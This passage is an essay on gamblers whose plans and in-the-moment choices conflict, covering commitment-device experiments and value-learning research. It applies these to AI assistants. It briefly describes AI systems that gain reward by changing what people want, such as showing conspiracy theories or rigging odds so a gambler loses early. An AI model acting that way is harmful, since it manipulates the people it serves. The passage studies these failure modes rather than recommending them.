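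An experimenter could separate a mistake from a real taste for long shots by offering the lottery matched to planned play alongside a certain payment with the same layout. People would name a price for each and then learn exactly what the certain payment is worth. Those who overprice both at first and then correct both were making a mistake, while those who price the certain payment correctly but still pay extra for the lottery like something about the risk.

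The experimenter would then explain the arguments for and against following expected utility theory, so that no one feels pushed towards either side, and ask again a few weeks later. The lotteries would need to use real money and offer chances of winning as small as those that attract gamblers. Some participants should also answer just after losing a bet, because if the taste for long shots disappears after a loss, it would support only the choice made before the loss.

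The size of the remaining premium would also matter. If people still paid extra for the risk, but only as much as a δ of 0.8 would imply, their taste for long shots would be real but too weak to justify the three-bet gambler's plan.

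## Whether wanting to be bound shows which choice is the true one

Even if a gambler's plan rests partly on a mistake about long shots, the gambler may have a view about which of their two choices should take priority. Someone who asks a casino to send them home after a $10 loss expects to want to keep gambling and asks to be overruled. This request looks like better evidence of what they truly prefer than the plan alone, because they have already considered the later choice and decided against it.

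Barberis's gambler who leaves the bank card at home does something similar. A naive gambler expects to leave after a loss anyway, so only someone who foresees breaking the plan, and would rather not, has a reason to leave the card behind. The sophisticated three-bet gambler would pay up to about $1.40 for a contract that held them to the whole plan.

### Who gambles when the limits are binding

Heimer and colleagues looked for this demand in people's decisions to start betting. In their main experiment, 95 per cent of the planners, who had to set binding limits, started to bet, compared with 82 per cent of the free players. They take the 13-percentage-point gap as a sign that some people foresee the reversal and gamble only if something will prevent it. The gap was about 9 points when they repeated the experiment with 10-cent bets, and about 12 when they gave people no money to start with.

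They also tested other explanations. Participants found planning, if anything, more complicated than free play, so simplicity did not explain its appeal. About 96 per cent started betting even in a version that asked for limits only after the first bet, so people were not starting just to avoid wasting the effort of making a plan.

Even so, the gap is evidence of a possible wish to be bound in only about one in seven of the planners who gambled. The others would probably have gambled even without limits, so their decision to start doesn't show whether they wanted limits. Nobody in the experiment chose between a binding version and a non-binding one.

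A study by Heimer and colleagues makes the gap harder to interpret. Participants set their limits knowing there was an even chance the limits would bind, which gave them a reason to choose seriously. They then learned which kind they had and decided whether to bet. Revisable limits attracted people about as well as binding ones did. Of the 149 people with revisable limits, 92.6 per cent started, compared with 93.5 per cent of those with binding limits and 85.0 per cent of free players.

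The limits worked much less well once play began. When someone reached a limit, the program told them and let them continue, and 80.7 per cent did. About 70 per cent of the limits reached were loss limits. In 56 per cent of cases where someone reached a loss limit, they kept overriding it until the last round.

Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", meaning that people overestimate how well a revisable limit will control them. On this explanation, the participants wanted to be bound but were wrong about what would bind them. Alternatively, setting limits may have drawn their attention to a plan with a small chance of a large win, and they may have liked the plan without caring whether it was binding. If so, the 13-point gap doesn't measure a wish to be bound. An experimenter could separate the explanations by telling people with revisable limits how often others override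 theirs, then asking what they would pay to make their own limits binding.

The study does show people breaking limits they had set in earnest, which the main experiment could not show. But the reversal was incomplete, since the skew of the results fell from 0.47 under the original limits to 0.28 in play but stayed positive. One reason is that players could stop only when they reached a limit, so nobody could stop early with a small win.

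A revisable limit can also do harm. If the sophisticated three-bet gambler goes in relying on a limit that will not hold, they get an evening they would have paid to avoid. Heimer and colleagues have a similar worry about a European rule that requires wealth managers to notify clients when a portfolio falls by 10 per cent in a quarter. The notice works like a revisable loss limit, and clients who expect it to protect them may buy riskier assets than they otherwise would.

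### What the cost estimates assume

Heimer and colleagues used simulations to estimate the cost of having no binding limit. They took people with Tversky and Kahneman's median loss aversion, varied α and δ, and calculated the sure sum each person would find as good as carrying out the best plan for 26 bets. This sum was as high as 166 per cent of one round's stake, or 83 cents on a 50-cent stake. A sophisticated gambler loses this amount by staying at home. A naive gambler loses it too, but also goes in and has an evening worse than staying at home, which raised the total loss to as much as 200 per cent of the stake, or $1.

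The same method gives much smaller figures for the three-bet gambler, about 12 per cent of the stake for the plan and −41 per cent for the real evening. Three bets allow a shorter winning run than 26 do.

All these figures use the plan as the benchmark, because they value every result with the weights a person gives it before the first bet. Heimer and colleagues defend that benchmark with the experiment in which people stated total limits after the first bet, and they describe the simulations as illustrative. If the benchmark is wrong, the simulations measure only how much people who have not yet started gambling dislike what they will do once they start.

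The three-bet gambler would pay $1.40 to be bound by the contract, but once the first bet is settled, they would put a slightly higher price on being free of it. If the bet wins, they would pay about $1.60 to go home with their $10 instead of playing on as agreed. If it loses, they would have to be paid about $1.60 to accept being sent home, even if they correctly foresee how they would play the remaining bets.

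### Choices between choices

Bernheim and Rangel consider whether people could settle such conflicts themselves by choosing which of their choices should count. Suppose someone prefers one option a day ahead and the other when the day comes. They have to decide beforehand which preference should govern, because afterwards there is nothing left to decide. They therefore make this decision at a distance from the reward, like the first choice, so it cannot settle whether distance improves or dulls their judgement.

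A gambler who asks for a binding limit at the casino door is still the person who made the plan, and no bet has yet won or lost. Unsurprisingly, the request favours the plan.

Bernheim and Rangel add that a request for a limit is another choice for the analyst to include in the welfare-relevant domain. Adding a choice can only remove rankings from their criterion, so including the request can't rank leaving above playing on. It could do so only if the analyst also excluded the bet after a loss, on the grounds that a choice between choices has more authority than an ordinary one. Defending that claim by saying that people would choose to give such choices more authority relies on a still higher choice, and so on without end. The higher choices might also disagree, since each could reverse the one below it.

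Agreement among all the choices in the series doesn't show what the gambler truly prefers if they make them all at home. They might want the limit, still want it after thinking about that wish, and approve of having thought about it, but this would show only that they are consistent while at home.

People pay to be held to their plans and never to their later choices because of the order of events. At the door, the gambler can restrict what they do at the table, but the gambler at the table cannot go back and stop themselves from agreeing to the restriction. We would see the same one-sided demand if the later choice were the true one, so the demand doesn't show that the plan is.

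A request to be bound still shows more than a plan alone, because someone who makes it, unlike a naive gambler, has foreseen what they would do without the restriction. It shows that, on arriving, they prefer the planned evening to the one they would otherwise have. This strengthens the objection to the naive gambler's decision to go in, but a defender of the later choice can accept it and still say that the gambler may change their mind once they have lost.

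### Limits requested during play and plans endorsed afterwards

Bernheim and Rangel's example has only one later moment, but a gambler makes a series of bets and can ask for a limit partway through. Someone who asks just after losing knows how the loss feels, so nobody can dismiss their request as based on an imagined loss.

But the limit they want may not be the original one. After a first loss, the three-bet gambler would ask the casino to hold them to the recovery plan, which allows another bet. If they foresee how they would otherwise play, that limit is worth about $2.40 to them, and they would rather have no limit than be sent home at once. Both now and at the door, the gambler asks to be held to a plan against their later choices, but the plans differ. They also make this request before the bets it restricts, so Bernheim and Rangel's objection applies again one bet later.

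It would be more telling if a gambler who had just lost asked the casino to send them home immediately. They are free to walk out, so they would ask only if they wanted to leave but expected to place the next bet anyway. The three-bet gambler would never ask, because they rank leaving last at that point. Someone with the cue-driven craving that Bernheim and Rangel describe in addicts might. A defender of the choice in the moment couldn't object that the request was made too far from the bet, because the gambler would have made it at the table, seconds before betting. The defender would need some other reason to count the bet and not the request.

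A gambler may also endorse the plan the next morning, when they know how the whole evening went. This avoids the objection that they made the plan before they had any experience of losing. But the endorsement is a statement about something they can no longer change, not a choice, and it may depend on luck, because someone who won their money back is less likely to say that they should have left. Researchers could check this by asking everyone who played past a limit and comparing those who recovered their losses with those who lost more. If both groups said they should have stopped, their answers would not just reflect how the evening ended.

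Asking gamblers after a bad evening to set a limit for their next visit would turn this hindsight into a real choice. They would know how losing feels and how they tend to react, which answers two of the main complaints about plans. But they would still be choosing away from the table, so this would not persuade someone who thinks that only a person at the table can properly judge the next bet.

### Signing up by mistake or under pressure

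So far the argument has assumed that people who accept a limit want its effect. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this assumption with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered each person a choice between $80 unconditionally and $80 only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the usual reason to accept it is to push oneself to exercise. The share who accepted it was 64 per cent for 8 visits, 49 per cent for 12 and 32 per cent for 16.

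They then offered the reverse, a contract that paid $80 only if the person visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Few gym members probably want a penalty for exercising, but between 27 and 34 per cent accepted this contract. People who took one kind of contract were more likely to take the other. In a later version of the paper, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They attribute this to errors in judging what the offers were worth, and note that people may also feel some pressure to say yes.

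If people wanted to be bound because they saw their own weakness clearly, those who saw it more clearly should accept binding contracts more often. Carrera and colleagues gave some gym members a record of their past visits and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made people more aware of their self-control problems but less willing to accept a contract that would cost them money if they missed an exercise target, perhaps because they now expected to miss it. The researchers estimate that accepting left people worse off by about $8 to $19 on average, depending on the target.

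Those losses do not carry over directly to gambling, because a limit that stops play has no target to miss and no penalty to pay. The confusion might carry over, though. The planners in Heimer and colleagues' study could choose limits in either direction, and the great majority chose loss-exit ones. Random error would not produce such a lopsided result, so it can't explain the direction they chose, but it could still explain part of their willingness to have limits.

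An experimenter could copy the gym test by offering gamblers a contract that sends them home after a small win and keeps them playing after a loss. If someone signed this contract as readily as the ordinary one, signing either would not show that they preferred the plan.

Some people sincerely want to be bound but choose a limit that is too weak. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income savers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Of those who took the account, 55 per cent defaulted and lost money. They may have defaulted because the penalties they chose were too small to overcome the temptation to stop saving.

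### What sports bettors do when offered limits

The spread of phone betting has made the effect of limits a practical question. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) cites studies linking legal sports betting in the United States to lower savings and more financial distress, especially among young men and financially vulnerable households. It also reports that 43 per cent of American adults thought in 2025 that legal sports betting was bad for society, up from 34 per cent in 2022. Neither finding shows what bettors themselves want, since people may accept some harm for the sake of something they enjoy.

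Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, measured more directly whether bettors want to bet less than they expect to. They surveyed frequent bettors three times over two months and linked the answers to records from their betting accounts. They asked how much the bettors would value a bonus for betting less in future. Someone who expects to bet too much values the bonus for its help in cutting back as well as for the money. On average, bettors valued it 12 per cent more than they would have if they had been happy with the amount they expected to bet.

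This is better evidence than acceptance of a limit, because it measures how strongly someone wants to change rather than recording a single yes or no. It suggests that bettors have a modest wish to bet less, but they expressed that wish in advance, so Bernheim and Rangel's objection also applies here. Brown and colleagues define a self-control problem as betting more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance, which already gives priority to the advance choice.

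Brown and colleagues found no evidence that bettors misjudged how much they would bet. This need not conflict with Heimer and colleagues' study, in which four in five people overrode their limits, because a bettor can correctly forecast two months of betting without knowing what they will do right after a loss. Brown and colleagues' bettors were also more educated than weekly sports bettors in general, and seemed less prone to bias.

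Brown and colleagues also prompted some bettors to decide whether to set the binding limits that betting companies offer. Some set limits, which partly reduced their excess betting, but many who thought they had a self-control problem refused. Their survey answers suggest that they didn't know how much they would want to bet in future and wanted to stay flexible. Refusing a limit is therefore no more decisive evidence of what someone truly prefers than asking for one. Someone who refuses may agree with their plan on most days but want the option of betting more on a big match. *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), a policy brief on the study from the Stanford Initiative for Financial Decision-Making, calls voluntary limits "largely ineffective", which is harsher than the study's finding that they solve part of the problem.

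The bettors' larger error affects their plans as well as their play. The average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar bet. Someone who sets a limit of $200 in bets a week may expect to lose nothing on average, but will lose about $15 a week on average if they bet it all. Had they known, they might have set a lower limit or chosen not to bet at all. Showing people their past results did not help, because on average they already had an accurate idea of those results and still expected to do better. Both the limit and the bets are suspect by Bernheim and Rangel's test of whether a person has processed the facts correctly.

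Self-exclusion goes further than a limit. The person asks a betting company or a regulator to bar them completely, usually for months or years. They give up the winning run along with the chasing, so their choice does not support a loss-exit plan, which is a plan to gamble. Like the sophisticated gambler who stays at home, they show that they prefer not gambling to gambling as they really would. Their decision leaves open whether they would rather leave or play on after a first loss. Defenders of the plan and of the choice in the moment can both respect the decision, because it concerns whether to gamble at all and rests on a correct forecast of how the person would gamble. The two sides would disagree again only if the person asked to bet before the ban ended.

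## What a value learner should conclude from the same bets

Even a complete record of a gambler's bets, limits and self-imposed bans doesn't settle what the gambler wants. A value learner can use the record to fit a model that predicts what the gambler will do, and more data can improve the model because its predictions can be checked against them. But the designer still has to choose which quantity in the model stands for what the gambler wants. More data can't guide that choice, because the model predicts the same bets whichever quantity the designer picks.

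### Five objectives from one set of numbers

Suppose a learner has recovered the three-bet gambler's α, λ and δ exactly and knows that the gambler is naive. It correctly predicts that the gambler will go in, leave after a first win and bet again after a first loss. The table shows what the gambler ought to do under five objectives that a designer could compute from α, λ and δ. The first column of verdicts assumes that nothing will hold the gambler to a plan.

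| Objective | At the door | After a first win | After a first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value as judged at the door | Stay out | Play on | Leave |
| Value as judged at the present moment | Stay out | Leave | Play on |
| Only what every moment agrees on | Stay out | No verdict | No verdict |
| Expected value, weighting removed | Stay out | Leave | Play on |
| Expected value, weighting and loss aversion removed | Go in | Leave | Play on |

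Four of the five objectives would keep this gambler out of the casino, but they disagree after the first coin toss. If the gambler loses that toss, a learner that evaluates bets from the gambler's position when entering the casino counts further betting as a loss of 0.459, while one that evaluates them from the gambler's current position counts it as a gain of 0.230.

Errors in fitting the model still matter, especially for some objectives. If the objective removes only the weighting, playing on after a loss is slightly better than leaving, but only because α is below 1. A learner that estimated α as 1.05 instead of 0.95 would recommend leaving.

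Existing algorithms that apply prospect theory to sequences of decisions differ on which preferences to serve. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a system to maximise the prospect theory value of its total reward over a whole run. With the three-bet gambler's numbers, the best plan is worth 0.129, so the system would learn to follow it and quit at the first loss. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* includes an algorithm that gradually turns a naive strategy into a sophisticated one. For the same gambler, it should arrive at the strategy of staying at home.

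In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, learners watched simulated users compare the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Each learner was scored by how much value its choices lost compared with the simulated user's own, so a user's extra weight on rare collisions counted as something the robot should respect. That is reasonable for a robot in a corridor, but the users judged one action at a time, so they never had a plan to depart from.

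### What a learner sees if it assumes consistency

Most methods don't have to choose an objective, because they assume that a person has only one ranking. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and computer scientists developed separate ways of inferring preferences from sequences of choices, but both assume that people maximise an expected reward. In their shared model, the best plan at the start remains the best plan later. A learner that uses this model must treat the gambler's reversal as a taste, a random error, or a response to something the analyst cannot see.

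A learner might count money at face value and allow that the gambler may like or dislike betting for its own sake. Fair bets leave the average total unchanged, so money explains none of the gambler's choices, and the learner has to conclude that the gambler enjoys betting when behind and dislikes it when ahead. If an assistant acts on that conclusion when choosing between two evenings with the same average result, it will pick the one that keeps the gambler behind for longer, which is close to the evening the gambler would have paid to avoid.

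A learner with a more flexible reward makes a mistake that is harder to notice. As the case against true preferences showed, an expected utility model with λ at 1.02 fits everything the gambler does in the casino. But the gambler's real λ is 1.5, and the difference matters outside the casino. There, the assistant would accept, on the gambler's behalf, an even chance of losing $10 or winning $10.30. The gambler would refuse that bet unless the prize were at least about $15.30.

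The learner also reverses the gambler's ranking of two lottery tickets for the whole evening, one with the results of the plan and the other with the results of the gambler's actual play. The consistent model values the plan's ticket at −0.030 and the other at 0.010, so an assistant would buy the ticket for actual play. The gambler at the door values them at 0.129 and −0.636.

This error is easy to expose by offering the gambler both tickets and seeing which one they take. Irregular behaviour is harder to interpret. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021), in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, find that the best plan in Barberis's casino can involve using a random device to help decide when to leave. A learner that treats all irregular stopping as error would misread a gambler who followed such a plan.

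Recent methods relax the assumption of consistency in other ways. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a language model's preferences together with flaws such as short-sighted planning, repeating the last action and occasional random choices, so that the flaws are not counted as preferences. The designer still has to decide which flaws to include. A habit of repetition, for example, would explain why a gambler bets again after a loss but not why they leave after a win.

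Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a person who starts out acting badly and improves with experience. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring this person's reward and show that no guarantee is possible for others. A naive gambler who learned from many visits might end up staying at home, like the sophisticated one. A value learner could then correctly conclude that the gambler prefers home to the evening they would really have. But it would see no evidence of the plan the gambler likes best, because the gambler never gets to carry it out.

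### Subtracting the bias

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to infer what people value while allowing for inconsistent choices. In one example, a simulated character called Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and eats there instead. If Alice chose almost at random, her route would reveal little about her preferences. Otherwise, the learner concludes that she is naive and values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them up close.

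In another example, a character eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. A learner that assumes consistency infers that the character prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The learner that allows for inconsistency puts the probability that the character prefers the café at 0.59. When the researchers showed the same three episodes to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the character preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

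In this learner, the preference is the utility before any discounting for delay. This is the long-run criterion from the debate about impatience, and Evans and colleagues support it by showing that the learner's explanations resemble those of human judges. They name finding another standard as a priority for later work. They also recognise that prediction is not enough, since a model might accurately forecast the behaviour of a daily smoker who wants to quit without identifying what the smoker values.

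For the three-bet gambler, the equivalent is to remove the probability weighting, as in the fourth row of the table. A method designed to correct for Alice's temptation would therefore favour betting again after a loss, which most onlookers would probably call giving in. Removing impatience favours the earlier choice, but removing probability weighting here favours the later one.

A learner may also be unable to find out what remains after the subtraction. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of someone who can join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the benefit one step after exercising has a value of 30. The person divides values one step away by 2 and values two steps away by 3. Beforehand, joining and then exercising looks worth −1 − 8 + 10,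 or 1, so they join. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15, or −1, so they go home.

A second person might get 1 from joining, lose 1 by exercising and gain nothing afterwards. This person also joins and goes home, and feels as strongly about each step as the first person does, so we couldn't tell the two apart even from a long record of occasional slips. Without the discounting, the first person should exercise, which gains them 13, while the second should join and never exercise.

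Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in almost any setting with a fixed end. Even unlimited data on behaviour under one kind of discounting leaves the reward too uncertain to work out the best behaviour under a clearly different kind. They leave prospect theory to future work. The three-bet gambler may be an easier case, because the learner can see the money at stake. But if the gambler also enjoys playing, as Barberis suspects most casino visitors do, the learner has to separate that enjoyment from the value of the winnings, and the ambiguity may return.

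### Why more behaviour cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a broader result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. So a learner that knows nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function, even if it knows the behaviour perfectly.

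Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations of a person's behavior are among the simplest, so a value learner can't count on the simplest explanation being right. In the gambler's case, these are that the gambler wants to do exactly what they do and always succeeds, wants nothing and acts by rote, or wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart, about as simple, in which the person has the reverse goals and pursues them backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only informally, that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones.

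A learner that fits cumulative prospect theory already assumes a lot about the planner, so it won't conclude that the gambler wants to go bankrupt. But a smaller version of the problem remains, because the designer must decide whether δ, λ and the fixed starting point each reflect a preference or a mistake. The last two rows of the table differ only in how the designer classifies λ.

Evidence about a person's thinking might help with some of this. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think, given his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The call fits both of these opposite goals, but her reasoning would reveal which one she has. Similarly, evidence about how the gambler perceives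 a 1 in 8 chance would help to show whether δ is an error, but not whether the gambler at the door has more authority than the gambler who has just lost.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation. They are hopeful about finding some, because people often agree on when others are being irrational. For gambling, that agreement may cover only half the problem, since many people would call chasing losses irrational but few would say the same of going home with a $10 win.

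### When the learner already knows every ranking

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, skip the problem of inference. They assume that a system knows a person's reward function at every moment, and how it changes, and ask which of these functions the system should serve. They compare eight objectives, some of which closely resemble those in the table. "Initial reward" judges everything by the person's first ranking, and "real-time reward" judges each step by the ranking held at that step. "Privileged reward" treats one ranking as correct, and Carroll and colleagues put the work of Evans and colleagues in this category.

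All eight have flaws. A therapy chatbot that followed a user's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user would later have come to question. A system that maximizes real-time reward can gain by changing what the person wants. In one example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but after seeing them he rates more of them at 100. Over more than two steps, a system that adds up his ratings gets the highest total by showing him the theories.

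Something similar could happen at a casino. The three-bet gambler refuses the next bet when ahead and accepts it when behind. If a system counted every accepted bet as a satisfied preference and could set the odds, it would score better when the gambler lost early.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious objective that accepts a policy only if all of the person's reward functions rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the accepted policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another. For the gambler, doing nothing means letting them play. The objective rejects holding them to the plan, because they would object after the first bet whether they won or lost. In many of the settings Carroll and colleagues examine, doing nothing is the only policy the objective accepts.

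The comparison with the casino is not exact, because Carroll and colleagues add up rewards step by step, whereas prospect theory values the whole spread of final results. Their examples are also deliberately tiny, which is enough to prove that each objective can fail but not to show how often it would. Still, the difficulty remains even though Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of the person's rankings, so a value learner could not remove it by estimating α, λ and δ better.

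### Recommendation systems and the impulsive self

Designers of recommendation systems face the same split at a much larger scale, since people may click on things they are not glad to have seen. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to rather than what they would want on reflection. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models users as choosing by a weighted mixture of an item's lasting value to them, called enrichment, and its immediate pull, called temptation. It argues that the recommender should aim for enrichment.

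In these models, the designer's labels determine the objective, since nobody will propose serving a component labeled temptation. For the gambler, people disagree about which choices deserve that label. Betting again after a loss looks like temptation, but so might taking a certain $10 and abandoning the winning run, and a system that checks only for excessive play would miss that.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, divides the user differently, into a rational part that decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive part that decides for how long. Users who look far enough ahead can teach the algorithm what they really want by refusing tempting items, while others end up serving the algorithm's goal. Even a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click, makes the teaching much easier.

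Applied to a casino, this model would count the decision to go in as evidence of what the gambler truly prefers, but not the decision to stay. This is backwards for the naive three-bet gambler, because only the decision to go in rests on a false forecast of their own behavior. The rational part of the user in Shirali's model doesn't make this mistake, so the model suits a user who knows their own impulses.

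### Keeping the moment in the record

A learner can avoid some of these errors by recording each ranking along with when the gambler holds it, instead of fitting one reward function to the gambler. At the door, the gambler prefers leaving to the recovery plan, but this preference reverses after a first loss. Both rankings are true whichever objective the designer favours, and a system that records them separately can still predict every bet.

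The learner can also separate two kinds of doubt. It may be unsure how much of δ is a taste and how much is an error, and experiments such as pricing a lottery beside a certain payment with the same layout could reduce that doubt. It may also be unsure whether the planner's ranking or the later gambler's counts, and watching more bets should not change that doubt. If each bet makes it more confident about whose ranking counts, its model contains a hidden assumption about who has authority.

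A value learner can ask the gambler what they prefer instead of only watching them bet, but the question may change the answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often form preferences while being asked about them, and argue that AI systems should look after how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets. A learner that asks for a loss limit may therefore help create the plan it records. Kanwal and Tran would want the gambler to endorse the resulting preferences on reflection, but applying that standard still requires a view about when the gambler is reflecting well.

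*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences shift too much with time and context to be the target for a general-purpose assistant, and proposes the ideal of a good assistant instead. On that view, the learner's record of the gambler's bets is evidence for the assistant to consider, but the decision about the next bet depends on what a good assistant owes someone whose preferences conflict.

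## When an assistant should stop a gambler who wants to play on

An assistant that has recorded both of the gambler's rankings must still decide what to do when the next bet comes up. Suppose the three-bet gambler bets by phone through an assistant that knows the plan and correctly predicts how the gambler will depart from it. The assistant can advise the gambler, decline to place a bet, or hold the gambler to a contract.

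### What each position tells the assistant to do

| What the assistant goes by | At the door | After a first win | After a first loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Admit the gambler only under a binding contract | Press for another bet | Stop the betting |
| The choice in the moment | Let the gambler in | Let the gambler leave | Place the bet |
| Both choices | Recommend the contract, or else staying out | Overrule nothing | Overrule nothing |
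| Preferences with the weighting removed | Advise staying out | Advise leaving | Advise another bet |
| The gambler's opportunities | Let the gambler in and offer limits | Let the gambler leave | Place the bet |

An assistant that follows the gambler's plan has to keep them out of the casino unless a contract can hold them to the plan, because without one they would do better to stay at home. Once they are in, the assistant stops them after a first loss and presses them to risk their $10 after a first win, although pressing them to play on might appear to serve the casino if seen alone.

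If the choice in the moment shows what a gambler truly prefers, the assistant has almost nothing to do except place bets. The one difficult case is a naive gambler's decision to enter the casino, because it rests on a false forecast.

If the gambler's plan and their choice in the moment both count, the assistant recommends the contract or, if there is no contract, staying at home. Once the gambler is at the table, it has no grounds for overruling them. But after a first loss, when it places the next bet, it can offer to hold them to the recovery plan. They prefer that plan to how they would actually play, both after the loss and on entering the casino.

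Without the weighting, the advice is that a gambler should stay out, but should bet again if already one bet down. Nobody should build an assistant that urges losing gamblers to keep betting for a gain worth about 40 cents.

Sugden's opportunity criterion has the assistant offer limits and impose none, though it clearly supports only the revisable kind.

### Telling the gambler how the evening will go

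These instructions conflict most after the first coin toss. Before play starts, nearly all the positions allow the assistant to tell a naive gambler how they are likely to play. It could show them this comparison.

| Result | The evening as planned | The evening as it will go |
|---|---|---|
| $30 up | 1 in 8 | Never |
| $10 up | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| Level | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| $10 down | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
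| $30 down | Never | 1 in 8 |

The comparison corrects the gambler's false belief about how they will behave, without any judgment on whether they should leave after a loss. A gambler who believes the comparison stays at home or asks for the contract. Defenders of the plan and of the later choice can both accept that result, and the gambler keeps every option. Only an analyst who removes both loss aversion and probability weighting from the gambler's preferences would prefer that they go in, for a gain worth less than 20 cents.

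The assistant has to show the gambler the full odds for both keeping to the plan and playing as they really would, because a summary could push them either way. They will finish ahead a quarter of the time if they keep to the plan and half the time if they play as they really would. Their real play would therefore look better if the assistant mentioned only the chance of finishing ahead, and worse if it mentioned only the chance of losing $30.

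A forecast may not persuade a gambler. The sports bettors studied by Brown and colleagues knew their past results and still expected to do better. An assistant also can't be sure how a particular person will play. It could instead tell the gambler that about four in five people in an experiment overrode a limit when they reached it, and let them judge whether they are different.

The forecast has less effect once the gambler has started playing. After a first loss, the three-bet gambler would bet again even if they believed the forecast. But the forecast can change the decision when many bets remain. The gambler with unlimited one-cent bets would leave at once if the assistant convinced them that they would keep replacing their limit until they were broke.

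### Reminders, payments and delays

The assistant could instead remind a gambler who has just lost that they meant to leave. This helps only if they have forgotten, and reminders had little effect in Fischbacher and colleagues' study of investors. A reminder also favours the plan. A designer who thinks it is neutral could check whether the assistant would also remind a winner that they had meant to keep betting.

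Reminders may also do harm. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that choosing can itself affect people's welfare through guilt, pride and anxiety. Their evidence comes from an experiment on sharing money and from surveys about economic decisions, but the point could apply to gambling. A gambler who bets again after a reminder faces the same odds and may feel guiltier.

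A small payment would do more. After a first loss, a gambler who foresees the rest of the evening would go home for about $1.60. At the door, they would have paid about $9.30 to go home at that point rather than play on as they really would. So at both times, they would rather go home with an extra $2 than play on. Few assistants can hand out money, but the gambler could leave $2 with the assistant at the door and forfeit it by betting again after a loss. In the three-bet example, this deposit would send home a gambler who foresees the rest of the evening, but one who still believes in the recovery plan would forfeit the $2 and bet.

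A delay can change what the gambler wants, even though it leaves every option open. Suppose the assistant makes them wait until the next day, and by then they count gains and losses from their new total. They would then refuse the two remaining bets, whether they had won or lost the first. The delay has moved their reference point, and whether this improves their judgement depends on whether counting from the previous evening's money was a mistake.

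In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2025) studied whether people treat a delay as a substitute for a limit. About 2,700 Americans made rules for a stranger who could open up to 25 boxes, each worth $20, one of which would wipe out all the winnings. Everyone could cap the number of boxes, and one group could also make the stranger wait a day before choosing. In that group, 38.7 per cent imposed the wait, and their caps were about as strict as other people's. People told that the stranger would have a day to think expected the stranger to open about one box fewer, but didn't set looser caps. Grossmann suggests that people use a wait to prevent moderate mistakes and a cap to prevent extreme ones.

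The caps were fairly generous, averaging 17.5 boxes, although people thought on average that the stranger should open 9.6. Opening more than 13 boxes raises the top prize but lowers the average winnings. Opening 13 gives a 48 per cent chance of $260, and opening 20 gives a 20 per cent chance of $400. The caps therefore mostly blocked long shots, which attract the three-bet gambler to the plan.

### Limits the gambler has authorised

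An assistant has a stronger case for stopping a gambler who asked it to. But a naive gambler who sets a $10 loss limit as a formality, sure that they will leave anyway, has not considered being stopped against their will. To authorise that, they have to expect that they may want to play on, know whether they will be able to change the limit, and have roughly the right idea of the odds. Agreeing to a limit is weak evidence that a gambler meets these conditions, since more than a quarter of gym members in a study by Carrera and colleagues accepted a contract that paid them to stay away from the gym. An assistant can check the conditions better than a form can, for instance by asking the gambler what should happen if they are $10 down and want another bet.

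The gambler must also be free to refuse. The experiment in *Paternalistic Interventions* (Bartling and Srinivasan, 2025) followed a design set out in advance (Bartling and Srinivasan, 2024). People chose between two bonuses, one of them hard to read, and a stranger could then either tell them which was larger or override their choice. People wanted help more often when they had a right to withhold consent, and they wanted information more often than a restriction. They gave or refused consent once, beforehand, and couldn't take back their consent after learning that the stranger meant to intervene. The study therefore doesn't show what people want when, like the gambler, they have agreed to a limit and then reach it.

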